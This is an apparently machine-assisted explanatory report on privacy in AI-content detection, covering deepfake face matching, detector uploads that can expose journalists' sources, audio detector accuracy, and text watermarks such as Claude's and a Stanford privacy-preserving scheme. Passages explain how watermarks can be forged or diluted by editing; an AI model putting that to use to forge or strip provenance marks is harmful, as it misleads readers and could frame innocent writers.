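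Suppose somebody uses AI to turn a woman's holiday photo into a nude image. If she has a copy of the fake, she can fingerprint it so that platforms can find other copies. If the abuser then generates another fake with a different pose and background, the light and dark areas move and the fingerprint no longer matches. She can't fingerprint the new image in advance because she has never seen it.

A face template can find the second fake because it describes her face rather than one particular picture. For the same reason, a leaked template would do more harm than a leaked image fingerprint. Someone with a stolen fingerprint could recognise copies of one image, but someone with a stolen template and compatible software could look for her in any photo or video, and she can't change her face.

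StopNCII's privacy has a drawback similar to that of blind checks. The service never sees the picture, so it can't tell whether somebody has submitted an intimate image or a politician's campaign photo. Platforms can avoid some wrongful removals by looking at matching posts first.

Face matching can't easily be done on the user's device, because a person's phone would have to download and search all 20 million videos uploaded to YouTube each day. The platform could instead search only the videos it already suspects are AI-made, as TikTok seems to do.

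Since May 2026, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Victims can use this process without enrolling their faces, but they have to find the first copy themselves.

### Private messages and encrypted services

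Platforms can scan private messages that they hold in readable form. On end-to-end encrypted services such as Signal and WhatsApp, only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys, so the servers can't read a message's Content Credentials, look for a watermark or run a classifier on it.

The recipient's app could check a file's Content Credentials on the phone, without sending data to anyone. If the file has lost its credentials, the recipient may have to upload it to a detector, which shows the detector's operator something the sender meant for one person. Similarly, when someone reports a WhatsApp contact, the app sends WhatsApp up to five of that contact's most recent messages.

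Companies could also put the scanner on everyone's phone and have it report what it finds. Apple proposed something close to this in 2021. Its software would have compared every photo with fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading it to iCloud, and alerted Apple after enough matches. Critics warned that governments could demand that Apple search for other images too, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. StopNCII also makes fingerprints on the user's device, but only of images the user chooses.

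Scanning encrypted messages for AI fakes would be harder to justify, because no list of new fakes exists to match against, so the phone would need a classifier. If the classifier wrongly flagged one photo in 1,000, someone who sent 20 photos a day would have an innocent one reported about every 50 days. Showing a warning only to the recipient would avoid these reports.

### Browser extensions

An AI-detecting browser extension can access more than a detector's website can, because it works on the pages people read. Pangram (2026) advertises a Chrome extension that labels posts on Twitter, LinkedIn and Substack as human or AI. Like Pangram's dashboard, the extension keeps a history of the text it submits.

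How much a user's history of checks reveals depends on what triggers a check. If the user has to select a passage, the history contains only passages they wanted to check, but if the extension checks every long post as it appears, the history becomes a list of what the person read. It could include posts in closed groups or paywalled newsletters, whose authors never agreed to a check. The topics alone can be revealing. For example, a month of posts about divorce lawyers and flats to rent could suggest that the person is leaving a spouse.

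Extensions that run on every site need broad access. Chrome warns users that such an extension can "read and change all your data on all websites", which includes webmail and medical portals. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission fined the antivirus maker Avast $16.5 million over claims that it had sold browsing data gathered partly through its extensions.

A safer extension would ask for access only to the sites it needs and send nothing until the user clicks. Running the classifier inside the browser would protect users even better, though with some loss of accuracy.

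### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Platforms could answer many of these worries by publishing exactly what they scan. YouTube says it scans new uploads, but it could also say whether its face search covers private and unlisted videos, and whether the person who enrolled can see matches in them. Other platforms could say whether their classifiers read direct messages and unpublished drafts. California already makes social media companies file reports on their terms of service with the attorney general, and those reports could include this information.

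Platforms should name the outside firms that receive posts, IDs or face scans, and say how long each firm keeps the data. Substack, for example, should say whether Pangram receives the reader's identity along with the text, and whether it keeps a writer's draft.

Independent auditors could test these statements. They could upload public, unlisted and private videos of a volunteer enrolled in likeness detection and see which ones produced a match. They could also inspect YouTube's systems for face data from people who hadn't enrolled, and measure how often the software confused two people and whether it did so more often for some ethnic groups. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms, but those cover platforms' duties under the Act and needn't include tests like these.

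If auditors found that YouTube deleted strangers' face data within seconds and never showed private videos to anyone else, its face search would be much more like the copyright check it already runs on uploads. If they found stored face templates of people who had never enrolled, YouTube's main assurance would be false. Regulators and courts would still have to decide whether European law lets YouTube scan those people's faces at all without consent.

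## Whether journalists can check a leaked file without exposing its source

A reporter who receives a leaked recording has to find out whether it is genuine without helping anyone identify the person who took a risk to leak it. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025), an evaluation of search tools for investigative documents, describes commercial cloud services as "often not sufficient" for such material, which some journalists read only on computers with no network connection.

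Skipping the check can also hurt people. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) describes a recording that spread online in January 2024, in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Several local outlets reported that the clip was unverified, but many reporters still went to interview parents, and the principal received death threats. Investigators later found that a disgruntled employee had made the clip with AI voice cloning. The police called on two forensic experts and FBI consultants to establish this, and officials didn't announce the result until late April.

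### One recording, from upload to log

Suppose a reporter receives a recording of a Monday meeting in which hospital managers discuss hiding a series of surgical deaths. A staff member downloaded it from the hospital's video-meeting system. The reporter worries that someone cloned the voices, and at 6:42 p.m. on Wednesday signs in to an online audio detector and uploads the file.

| What the reporter sends | What it can reveal |
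|---|---|
| The sound | Names, voices and which meeting it was; in a recording made by phone, the loudest voice may belong to the person holding it |
| The file's metadata | When and with what device or software someone made the recording, and sometimes a place or user name |
| The account | The reporter's name, employer and work email |
| The query | The time, the IP address, the file's length, perhaps its hash, and the result |

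The service can learn all of this. Its cloud host stores the file and can often decrypt it, unless the service encrypts it with a key the host doesn't hold. Even then, the host can see when the data arrived, how much there was, and which address it came from.

Anyone with a valid legal demand could get whatever either company has kept, and the reporter might not hear about it in time to object. In May 2013, the Associated Press disclosed that the US Justice Department had secretly obtained two months of records for more than 20 AP phone lines during a leak investigation. A reporter whose own files are at stake can fight in court. After the FBI seized records from a Washington Post reporter, a judge halted the search, Freedom of the Press Foundation reported. A detection company has less reason to go to court because it has no source to protect.

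### What the query reveals by itself

If the service deletes the audio immediately and keeps only the query log, the log still shows that a health reporter checked a 14-minute, 8-second audio file at 6:42 p.m. on Wednesday. If the hospital saw the log before publication, it would know that the reporter had a recording, and the length would suggest that it was of Monday's meeting.

The leak must also have happened before the query. Nine people might have downloaded the meeting by the time the article appeared, but only two before the query at 6:42 p.m. on Wednesday. The hospital could then cut its list of suspects from nine to two, even if the log contained none of the recording. A hash in the log would confirm that the reporter had the same file as the hospital, and would match one person's copy if the meeting system puts a different identifier in each download.

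Checking a leaked file has exposed its source before. In 2017, The Intercept received a classified report on Russian hacking, and a reporter showed a copy to outsiders to check that it was real. According to the FBI's affidavit, creases in the copy suggested that somebody had printed the report. Six people had printed it, and one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. She was arrested and went to prison.

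### The journalists' uploads that became a dataset

TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service, opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to the public that September. Under its terms, what users shared would "not be private", and TrueMedia, its partners and others could use it "in lots of different ways".

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a public research collection of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, drawn from the service and from social media. Most of the files came from sites such as X and TikTok, where they were already public, but direct uploads were also among the five most common origins. Seven people examined and labelled the files. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out images with realistic faces and ran files through detectors from companies including Hive, Pindrop and Reality Defender.

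Chandra and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the collection holds no personal identification information, such as email addresses or medical records. But they kept only images and videos with realistic faces, and a face or voice can identify a person just as an email address can. No leaked file is known to have ended up in the collection, but a reporter who uploaded one would have had no promise of privacy.

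TrueMedia announced its closure in *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025), after analysing more than 60,000 items. It gave users six days to download their histories and promised that "all accounts and data will be securely closed", wording that does not explicitly promise deletion. The collection appeared two months later.

### What newsrooms and their advisers do

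Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, is unusual in judging detectors partly on how they handle data. When its innovation team compared three free audio detectors in August 2025, its requirements included clear information on what happens to user data, which none of the tools fully provided. DW Innovation's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test* reports that Hiya promised only that uploads were "not sold to third parties". Neither Deepfake Total nor the DeepFake-o-meter clearly disclosed what it did with uploads, although the DeepFake-o-meter asks before each one about sharing with researchers.

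The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC runs Deepfake Total, whose front page offers to analyse suspicious audio files and "automatically share them with the security community". A hurried reporter could miss that warning. The sharing helps people who study scam calls, but it makes the tool unsuitable for confidential recordings. If an analysis is slow, the site also gives the user a web address for finding the result later. The site needs no login, so anyone who obtained the address might be able to open the result.

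The accuracy wasn't good enough to justify the risk either. On ten clips, Hiya was right about four and Deepfake Total about seven. The six audio models on the DeepFake-o-meter sometimes disagreed about the same clip, with scores from 0.1% to 99%. Ten clips are far too few to rank the tools. DW Innovation has worked with the makers of two of them, but it doesn't recommend using any of them alone.

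The BBC builds its own detectors and says one reason is to keep control over sensitive content. Few newsrooms can do the same, because many have small technical budgets and little engineering expertise.

Human-rights investigators face the same choice, often with more at stake for the people recorded. In the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*, shirin anlen and Raquel Vázquez Llorente of WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, say it is uncertain how detection platforms store and use the files they receive. They call it "vital to weigh the privacy and security risks" when a file could endanger the people it shows.

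A simple way to apply this advice is to ask whether the file is already public. Resemble AI's *Press Access Tier* advertises only cases that involve published material, including a White House photograph of an arrested activist that The New York Times checked in January 2026. Uploading it revealed little except the newspaper's interest. To get the free tier's 90 scans a month, reporters must give their name, outlet, work email and what they plan to use the tool for. Those questions are reasonable for a viral video, but reporters may be reluctant to answer them when checking a leak.

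### Sending less

A reporter who decides to use an outside service anyway can keep the original offline and upload a 30-second excerpt containing only the disputed voice and no names. The excerpt has a different length and hash from the full recording, which removes two of the hospital's best clues. The upload time and the account are still clues, though an account shared by the whole newsroom would hide which reporter uploaded the excerpt.

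Detection software may need only a short excerpt. Deepfake Total analyses at most 90 seconds of audio, and the clips in a leading test of audio detectors average under five seconds. But a verdict on 30 seconds of a recording doesn't rule out a cloned sentence inserted somewhere in the other 13 minutes.

Software can remove a recording's metadata without changing the sound, by copying the sound into a new file. Playing the recording aloud and recording it again also removes the metadata, but it damages the traces that detectors rely on. When anlen and Vázquez Llorente tested a fake robocall in President Biden's voice, the detector rated the downloaded file 74% likely to be fake but a re-recorded copy "highly likely real".

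DW Innovation advises journalists to get the original file whenever possible, because it tends to give the most reliable result. But the original often also reveals the most about the source.

### How much accuracy a local detector costs

Running a detector on the newsroom's own computer avoids uploading the file, and until recently the main objection was its accuracy. In June 2026, the *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* from Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, found that nine downloadable detectors scored between 47.6% and 62.9% on a set where guessing would score 50%. One labelled every clip fake. The best commercial system scored 98.05%.

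By October, a downloadable model called pellav2 had reached 95.82%. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) analyse that release of the table in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Their own company's ARCAS models came first with 99.93%. Podonos holds the correct answers and does the scoring.

Those figures show what a reporter would lose by staying offline. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 recordings like this one are fake. Pellav2 misses 2.8% of fakes and wrongly flags 5.5% of genuine recordings, so it would flag 194 fakes and 44 genuine recordings. This means 82% of the flagged recordings would be fake. Of the 762 it passed as genuine, about six would be fake.

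The table shows the same calculation for two commercial systems and for people listening unaided. The last row is based on 35,532 judgements by 1,768 people in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Listeners correctly identified 71.2% of fake clips and 64.1% of real ones.

| Method | Chance the recording is fake after a "fake" verdict | Chance it is fake after a "genuine" verdict |
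|---|---|---|
| ARCAS, a commercial service | Over 99% | Under 0.1% |
| Resemble AI's DETECT-3B Omni, a commercial service | 91% | 0.4% |
| pellav2, on the newsroom's computer | 82% | 0.7% |
| Listening | 33% | 10% |

If the local tool labels a recording genuine, uploading it to a commercial service adds almost nothing. The services are clearly better only when the result is "fake", and a reporter would investigate further in that case anyway. Running the local tool first would keep about three-quarters of recordings off anyone else's servers.

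The real figures for leaked audio are probably worse than Podonos's. Podonos uses short English clips, and the genuine ones come from standard speech collections, including audiobook readings, whereas a leaked recording may come from a phone in a pocket. Podonos also made versions of its clips that imitate phone calls, but hasn't published results for them. WITNESS's *TRIED Benchmark* describes a case in which forensic experts using AI detectors couldn't determine whether a leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures was real, because the recording was poor quality, heavily compressed and had background music.

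Local tools for checking images are also catching up. Chandra and colleagues found that the best commercial model classified 82% of the images correctly, while three open-source models scored 61% to 69% even after further training on part of the collection. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that more carefully tuned open-source models match the leading commercial ones on the same collection. The private tools that journalists need improved partly through files that other journalists had uploaded to a service that did not promise privacy.

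*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 image detectors, and the commercial services had the best median score. Only 21 of its 100 test images were real, so one mistake on a real photograph changes a detector's false positive rate by almost five percentage points. The paper also notes that running an open-source detector requires a computer with a suitable graphics processor.

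### Asking an expert, or nobody

Specialists can weigh evidence that software ignores. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) treats detectors mainly as tools for forensic experts who know how the tools fail. Since 2023, WITNESS has run a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that connects journalists and human-rights defenders with such experts. WITNESS's *News and Events* describes a Brazilian branch set up for the October 2026 elections. The Force's pilot drew on about 40 researchers and commercial specialists, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). A reporter with a leak should ask to work with one named expert rather than the whole group.

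The reporter should also ask what the expert will do with the file. When Chandra and colleagues' labellers had no outside confirmation, they called a recording fake only if they heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. They also searched the web for quotations from the files. An expert who did the same with the hospital recording would send it to two companies and type the managers' words into a search engine.

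Many checks need no detector. Henk van Ess, a specialist in open-source investigation, told GIJN that "60 to 70% of visual forensics is human, not tech". He suggests starting with where an item first appeared and whether the weather, shadows and landmarks fit the claim. If a leaked recording exists nowhere else, the reporter can't trace where it first appeared, but can compare it with the managers' diaries, ask another person who was in the room, and finally ask the hospital to respond to the quotations. That last step also reveals the leak, but the reporter chooses when to take it and can warn the source first.

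Reporters who use a detector should also check the file in other ways. CJR cites a 2024 University of Mississippi experiment in which journalists sometimes relied too much on a detector, especially when it confirmed their first instinct.

| Option | Who is exposed to the file | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local open-source detector | Nobody outside the newsroom | Free software, a capable computer and someone to maintain it | 95.82% for the best audio model on clean clips; near chance for most others |
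| Commercial detector installed in the newsroom | Nobody outside, if it sends nothing back | Negotiated; Resemble AI offers this to outlets with data-handling requirements | Probably close to the online version |
| Online service under a no-retention contract | The service and its host, briefly; a record of the query may remain | Negotiated | Up to 99.93% on clean clips |
| Trusted expert | One person, plus any tools they use | A fee or a favour, and often days of waiting | Strong when context is available, weak on poor audio |
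| No detector | Nobody | Reporting time | Depends on witnesses and documents |

A no-retention contract protects a source better than a promise on a web page. The 2025 court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats didn't apply to customers with such contracts. The contract should cover the query log as well as the file, because in the hospital example the log alone was enough. Blind checks won't help here because the tested version works only on watermarked text.

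### Publishers checking their own writers

Publishers also send detectors material that wasn't leaked. The Star's *Sick of AI-generated content?* (2026) reports that Pangram has contracts with publishers that want to crack down on AI writing. World History Encyclopedia, which gets about a quarter of its text submissions from volunteers, is connecting Pangram to the software its editors use to review submissions.

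In September 2026, Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, began using Made by Humans, a tool it developed with the software company Flip-Pay. It did so because its reporters had found more than 1,000 articles in mainstream media that quoted fake or AI-generated experts. Press Gazette also surveyed more than 200 people in the news business, and 63.5% said their publication couldn't reliably check for unauthorised AI use. Press Gazette sells the tool, so it has an interest in that result.

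Press Gazette's newsroom tool works inside the system where journalists write and publish. It labels each item "AI Generated", "AI Assisted" or "Human Made", according to the Association of Online Publishers' announcement *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling editors to check for AI-generated content* (2026). Pangram analyses the text, and the company identifAI handles images, video and audio. The tool "records each review and interaction" and gives publishers an audit trail.

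The announcement doesn't cover how long these records last, whether writers can see them, or what Pangram and identifAI keep. Freelancers have the most to lose, because an editor can stop commissioning them without giving a reason. If a freelancer files 200 articles a year and Pangram wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, as the company claims, the chance of at least one false flag is about 2%. At one in 1,000, Pangram's worst rate on admissions essays in a study by Isley and colleagues, the chance is 18%. The "AI Assisted" label is riskier, because counting mixed verdicts sharply raised Pangram's errors in the same study.

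In the EU and Britain, freelancers can ask a publisher for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which should normally include any verdict linked to their name. Few would know that a verdict existed. Publishers could show each writer the result when it arrives and delete it after any dispute ends.

The EU exempts text that a person has reviewed from its labelling rule, and the audit trail can help publishers claim that exemption. But a record of who reviewed each article, when, and who took responsibility for it would also help, without giving the writer an AI score.

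An automatic check can also undo a reporter's precautions. If the reporter on the hospital story keeps the recording offline but writes the article in a system that checks every draft, the quotations could reach outside companies before publication. A draft may also contain notes to the editor about who the source is. Newsrooms need a way to switch the check off for investigative stories, and the safest default would be not to check those stories until an editor chooses to.

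### Testing detectors on newsroom recordings

Nobody has published a comparison of local and commercial detectors on the kind of recordings that reach newsrooms in confidence. Many news organisations hold old leaked recordings that the people in them later admitted were genuine. They could test both kinds of detector on those recordings without exposing anybody, as long as the commercial ones were installed on their own machines.

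Testing online services would require staged recordings. Actors could record meetings on a phone in a pocket, and software could clone their voices to produce fake versions. Testers should also include calls and files sent through messaging apps, and publish the errors for each kind separately.

A test would need roughly 670 genuine recordings for each detector to reliably distinguish a false positive rate of 5.5% from one of 2.5%, though fewer might be enough if every detector checked the same ones. Most newsrooms don't have that many, so a group such as the European Broadcasting Union would have to pool recordings from several of them.

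If the best local detector scored within a few points of the online services, uploading a confidential recording would be hard to defend. If its accuracy dropped to near chance while the services stayed accurate, newsrooms would have a strong reason to pay for commercial detectors that they can run on their own machines. The Nigerian case suggests that local and online detectors might all fail on bad audio, in which case reporters would do better to look for a second person who was in the room.

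## Whether watermarks and file credentials identify the author

The details stored with a leaked recording can expose its source, and AI companies now add watermarks and file credentials to what their systems produce. The companies generally say these marks show only that AI was involved. Critics worry that the marks also identify the person who used the AI, or that a company could later change them to do so.

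### Marks with and without a number

The simplest watermark carries one bit of information, because it is either present or absent. If a company marks every customer's text with the same key, a detector can show that the company's AI probably chose the words, but the watermark doesn't distinguish one customer from another.

A watermark can also carry a number. For example, a company using the green-red method could hide a number made of 32 ones and zeros, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. The secret key assigns each token to one of the 32 digits. The software favours green tokens where the digit is a one and red tokens where it is a zero. The detector then recovers each digit from the majority colour of its tokens.

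Reading a 32-digit binary identifier from a watermark takes far more text than detecting the watermark, because each digit must be decided by a majority of its own tokens. If 70% of the tokens follow the mark, a yes-or-no test with a z-score threshold of 4 works on about 100 tokens. Reading all 32 digits correctly 95% of the time would take about 1,600 tokens, although error-correcting codes could reduce that.

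A number in a watermark can identify a customer without containing a name. A company could pick a random number for each chat and keep a private table linking it to the account. The number would mean nothing to outsiders, but the company, or a court that ordered it to hand over the table, could look up the customer. California's law already requires a unique identifier in the hidden marks on AI images, video and audio. Whether that identifier can be traced to a person depends on what the company stores with it.

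A company could also identify customers by giving each one a separate key, without hiding a number in the text. To find out who generated a text, it would test the text against every key. With a million customers and a threshold of 4, a human-written text would match about 32 keys by chance, on average. Raising the threshold to 6 would cut that to about one false match per thousand texts. A text with 70% green tokens would then need to be about 225 tokens long to be detected, instead of 100, which is still only the length of a short essay.

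### What a one-bit mark still gives away

Teachers, editors and employers usually know who handed in a text. A teacher who detects a one-bit watermark in a student's essay therefore learns that the student used a particular company's AI.

A watermark can narrow the search for an anonymous writer. Suppose someone in an office of 30 people sends the directors an unsigned complaint, and only four staff have accounts with the AI company whose watermark it carries. If the directors can get the text checked, they have four suspects instead of 30, unless somebody used a private account. If the writer used the AI to translate the complaint, the watermark may lead the directors to look at staff who are less confident in English.

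Stored records could link a marked text to the account that generated it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't normally keep prompts and answers sent through its API, but it requires them to be stored for 30 days for its Fable and Mythos models. If a marked text turned up within that time, investigators could identify the company from the mark, and a search of the stored answers could find the account. When customers use these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud provider holds the stored data, so investigators would have to ask that provider.

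### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the main test case for these worries in August 2026. According to PPC Land, the company first announced the marking on August 10 in an update to a help page. The page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, says that models launched in the EU on or after August 2 mark their text from launch. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published on August 14, explains the method.

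Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text changes how the software chooses between likely words, without changing the model's probabilities as the green-red method does. If "overcast" and "grey" are both good continuations of "The weather today was cold and", a random number normally decides between them. The watermarking software instead calculates that number from a secret key and the last few words. Someone with the key can repeat the calculation across a whole text and check whether the word choices match.

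Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that could identify a user, an organisation or a chat. It compares watermarking to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, and somebody who knew pi could later work out where the moves came from, but they would learn nothing about the players.

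Outsiders can't inspect the key, but they could test part of this claim. Volunteers with different accounts could ask Claude to continue the same sentence thousands of times. The same preceding words should bias the choice of the next word in the same way across accounts if everyone shares one key, and in different ways if each account has its own. The test could miss special treatment of a few targeted customers, since the volunteers might not include them.

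The help page now lists 19 models whose output is marked, including older ones such as Opus 3. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how random the output is. Marking applies worldwide, in Anthropic's own apps and API and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A person who has never opened an Anthropic product may therefore produce marked text through another company's app that runs on Claude.

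Users cannot turn the watermark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Those who object can rewrite the text, switch to another company's model, or run an unmarked model on their own computer. Switching may not help for long, because other major AI companies have signed the same EU code and must also mark text.

People disagree about whether Anthropic had to mark text outside Europe. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka asked why the company couldn't mark text for EU users only. Someone replied that Anthropic can't know where a text will end up when Claude writes it, so marking everything is the only reliable way to comply. United Nations University calls worldwide marking a choice that the law doesn't require, and suspects that one system was cheaper to run than two. Anthropic's explanation is closer to the university's. The company says it lacks "a durable way to scope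 it by region" and will keep evaluating other approaches, which suggests that marking could become regional later.

### Text that Claude only edited

The watermark attaches only to words that Claude chooses. Anthropic says that when Claude only proofreads a person's text, the result may contain too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. A translation by Claude is marked throughout because Claude chooses every word.

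The green-red arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much Claude can edit a person's text before the watermark becomes detectable, although Claude's scheme works differently. Suppose a report has 1,000 words, each one token, and that 70% of Claude's words and half of the person's are green. If Claude changes 30 words, the expected score is about 0.4, which is indistinguishable from chance. The score reaches the usual detection threshold of 4 at about 320 changed words and 6.3 at 500. Asking Claude to fix the commas would therefore leave no detectable mark, but asking it to make the report read better could mark the text as strongly as something Claude wrote from scratch.

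Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark* warns that a brief that a lawyer wrote and then sent to Claude for grammar fixes or translation may carry the same kind of signature as one that Claude drafted entirely. The warning is accurate for translation but, if Anthropic's account is right, overstates the risk for grammar fixes alone. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises a similar problem for press officers who use Claude to clean up releases that people drafted.

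Anthropic concedes that the watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". United Nations University points out that professors, hiring managers and courts don't read Anthropic's help centre before deciding what a mark means, so they may never see that warning.

Authors also lose control over whether to disclose AI use. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, writes that this decision "is rapidly shifting away from the author". A researcher who writes a paper in Portuguese and translates it with Claude can still explain this to a journal, but can no longer decide whether the journal could find out.

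Someone could also forge a watermark on another person's writing. United Nations University cites 2024 experiments from ETH Zurich, which didn't involve Claude, in which attackers spent less than $50 on queries to a watermarked model and then forged its watermark with more than 80% success. If a watermark only shows that text is AI-made, a forged one would cast suspicion on whoever's name is on the text. If watermarks carried account numbers, a forger could frame a particular customer.

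### The reaction to the watermark

Dozens of people said on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions, according to an August 14 Business Insider report summarised in Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). Four users confirmed to Business Insider that they had cancelled, including one who had been paying for Claude Max, which starts at $100 a month. Anthropic replied that cancellations hadn't risen overall. Gizmodo also thought the protest might be a blip, and noted that some people who said they were leaving blamed an unrelated newspaper article.

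The users' reasons matter more for privacy than their number. Some admitted that they didn't want clients or schools to detect AI work that was supposed to be human-made. For them, the mark does what European lawmakers intended. Others used Claude for editing or translation and feared that employers or clients would misread a positive result. Anthropic correctly explains that the mark doesn't prove authorship, but this helps these users only if their employers or clients accept it.

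Writers also objected to watermarking's effect on word choice. The technology blogger Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a tool should always pick the best word it can. Gruber accepts compromises over speed and cost because they serve the user, but not a compromise that serves somebody else. 404 Media quotes the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, who says Anthropic "declares words fungible, language random, choice meaningless".

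Gruber describes a biased coin that favours green words, which fits the green-red method better than Claude's. Under Claude's method, a random number would have settled the choice anyway. Google DeepMind compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers from Gemini and found no significant difference, and people who saw such answers side by side rated them equally good. This answers most of the complaint about quality, but not the complaint that users pay for a tool that marks their text for other people's benefit and that they can't switch the mark off.

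Some users were already suspicious because the software developer Vincent Schmalbach had found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, varied the punctuation in a line giving the date. The punctuation depended on the computer's time zone and the web address the user had chosen for sending requests. Few people would notice the variation, but a computer receiving the request could read it. The tool marked users' requests, not Claude's answers, so this doesn't contradict what Anthropic says about the text watermark. But it shows that ordinary-looking text can carry information about a user's setup.

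### Who can check for Claude's marks

Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* offers a free tool that anyone can use to check a file for Claude's Content Credentials. The tool runs in the browser, so the file never leaves the device and Anthropic stores nothing. Claude attaches these credentials to image files such as PNGs and JPEGs, and Anthropic says they contain nothing that identifies the user.

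The public can't check text. On August 14, Anthropic promised a detection API "soon", and the current help page describes it as a private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access. So can some businesses that must check their own Claude output to comply with the law.

A university could test a student's essay, but the student probably couldn't test it before handing it in or repeat the test after an accusation. The university could reduce this imbalance by showing the student the exact text it tested and the full result. A student who used Claude only to correct grammar could ask the university to test an earlier draft.

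It is less clear what data the text detector keeps. Anthropic's retention page lists storage rules for dozens of API features, but not for watermark detection. An organisation that uses the API has to send Anthropic its text, so a newspaper or law firm should get the retention terms in writing before using it.

### Measuring AI use without judging any one text

Many people who want to detect AI use don't need to know who used it. A journal might want to know what share of its submissions were AI-written, or a university whether AI use had doubled in a year. Han and Hashimoto proposed a watermark for this purpose in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (November 2026). It gives good estimates across many texts but little information about any one of them.

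The two Stanford computer scientists adapted an old survey method. People often lie when researchers ask whether they have used illegal drugs. A randomised survey changes some answers by chance, so nobody can be sure that a particular "yes" is true. The researchers know how often this happens, so they can still estimate how common drug use is in the whole group.

The Stanford watermark gives a whole text one colour instead of colouring every token. The secret key makes about half of all possible texts green and half red. When somebody asks the AI for an essay, the software works as follows:

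1. It generates a complete draft and looks up its colour.
2. If the draft is green, the software returns it to the user.
3. If the draft is red, the software returns it 37% of the time. Otherwise it discards the draft and generates a new one.

The software returns about 37% of red drafts because its privacy setting, ε (epsilon), is 1, and e⁻¹ is about 0.37. Differential privacy uses the same measure. Out of 1,000 drafts, about 500 are green, and the software returns them all. It also returns about 184 of the 500 or so red ones. About 73% of the 684 returned drafts are therefore green, compared with about 50% of human-written texts.

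A green result is therefore weak evidence about a single text. It multiplies the odds that the text came from the AI by 0.73 ÷ 0.5, or 1.46. A teacher who thought there was a 20% chance that an essay was AI-written would raise that to 27% after a green result, which is too low to justify an accusation, and lower it to 12% after a red one.

Across a large collection, the small difference adds up:

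share of marked texts = (share of green texts − 0.5) / (0.731 − 0.5)

If 1,139 of 2,000 essays are green, the green share is 56.95%, and the formula gives about 30%. The person counting does not learn which essays make up that 30%.

A higher privacy setting gives more precise estimates but reveals more about each text. The table assumes that half of ordinary texts are green. The last column comes from Han and Hashimoto's tests on mixtures of 2,000 short passages of web-style text. About 90% of the estimates in those tests fell within the listed distance of the average estimate.

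| Privacy setting ε | Marked texts that are green | A green result multiplies the odds of AI use by | A red result multiplies them by | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.46 | 0.54 | ±7.2 percentage points |
| 2 | 88% | 1.76 | 0.24 | ±4.0 points |
| 3 | 95% | 1.91 | 0.09 | ±3.1 points |

A green result can at most roughly double the odds that a text is AI-made, because half of human texts are also green. At higher settings, a red result can nearly clear a writer, which could help a student accused of using AI.

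With ε at 1, the estimates were too high or too low by an average of only 0.4 points, so the error came mostly from chance. Han and Hashimoto also tried a harder case, in which 100 essays answered the same question, and the typical error was about 11 points with ε at 2. Estimates for computer code were worse, because an AI often solves the same programming problem in nearly the same way, so the colours vary less randomly than the formula assumes. Small shares of AI use are also hard to measure. If the true share were 4%, an estimate with a spread of 7 points couldn't rule out zero.

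The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The method needed about 1.5 drafts for each answer when ε was 1, so writing every draft in full would take roughly 50% more computation than writing one. In the experiments the colour depended only on the first 50 or 100 tokens, so a company could perhaps reduce this by discarding red drafts early.

Editing is a bigger weakness, because changing one word in the part that determines the colour gives the text a new, random colour. If 30% of essays came from the AI and students changed a word there in 40% of those, the formula would give about 18%. Han and Hashimoto hope that people will have less reason to disguise their text if a mark can't expose them, but they didn't test this.

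The protection also weakens with repeated use. Suppose a student hands in 20 AI-written essays and 15 are green. The odds that the student used the AI throughout rise about 13-fold, so an initial probability of 20% becomes 77%. Survey researchers avoid this by reusing one random answer for each person. That wouldn't work here, because a student whose 20 marked essays were all green would stand out from human writers, whose essays vary in colour.

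Anthropic's assurance about quality does not cover privacy. Methods like Claude's leave the odds of each word unchanged on average over all possible keys, but a company uses one particular key. Someone who has that key can tell marked text from unmarked text, and can do so more confidently the longer the text is.

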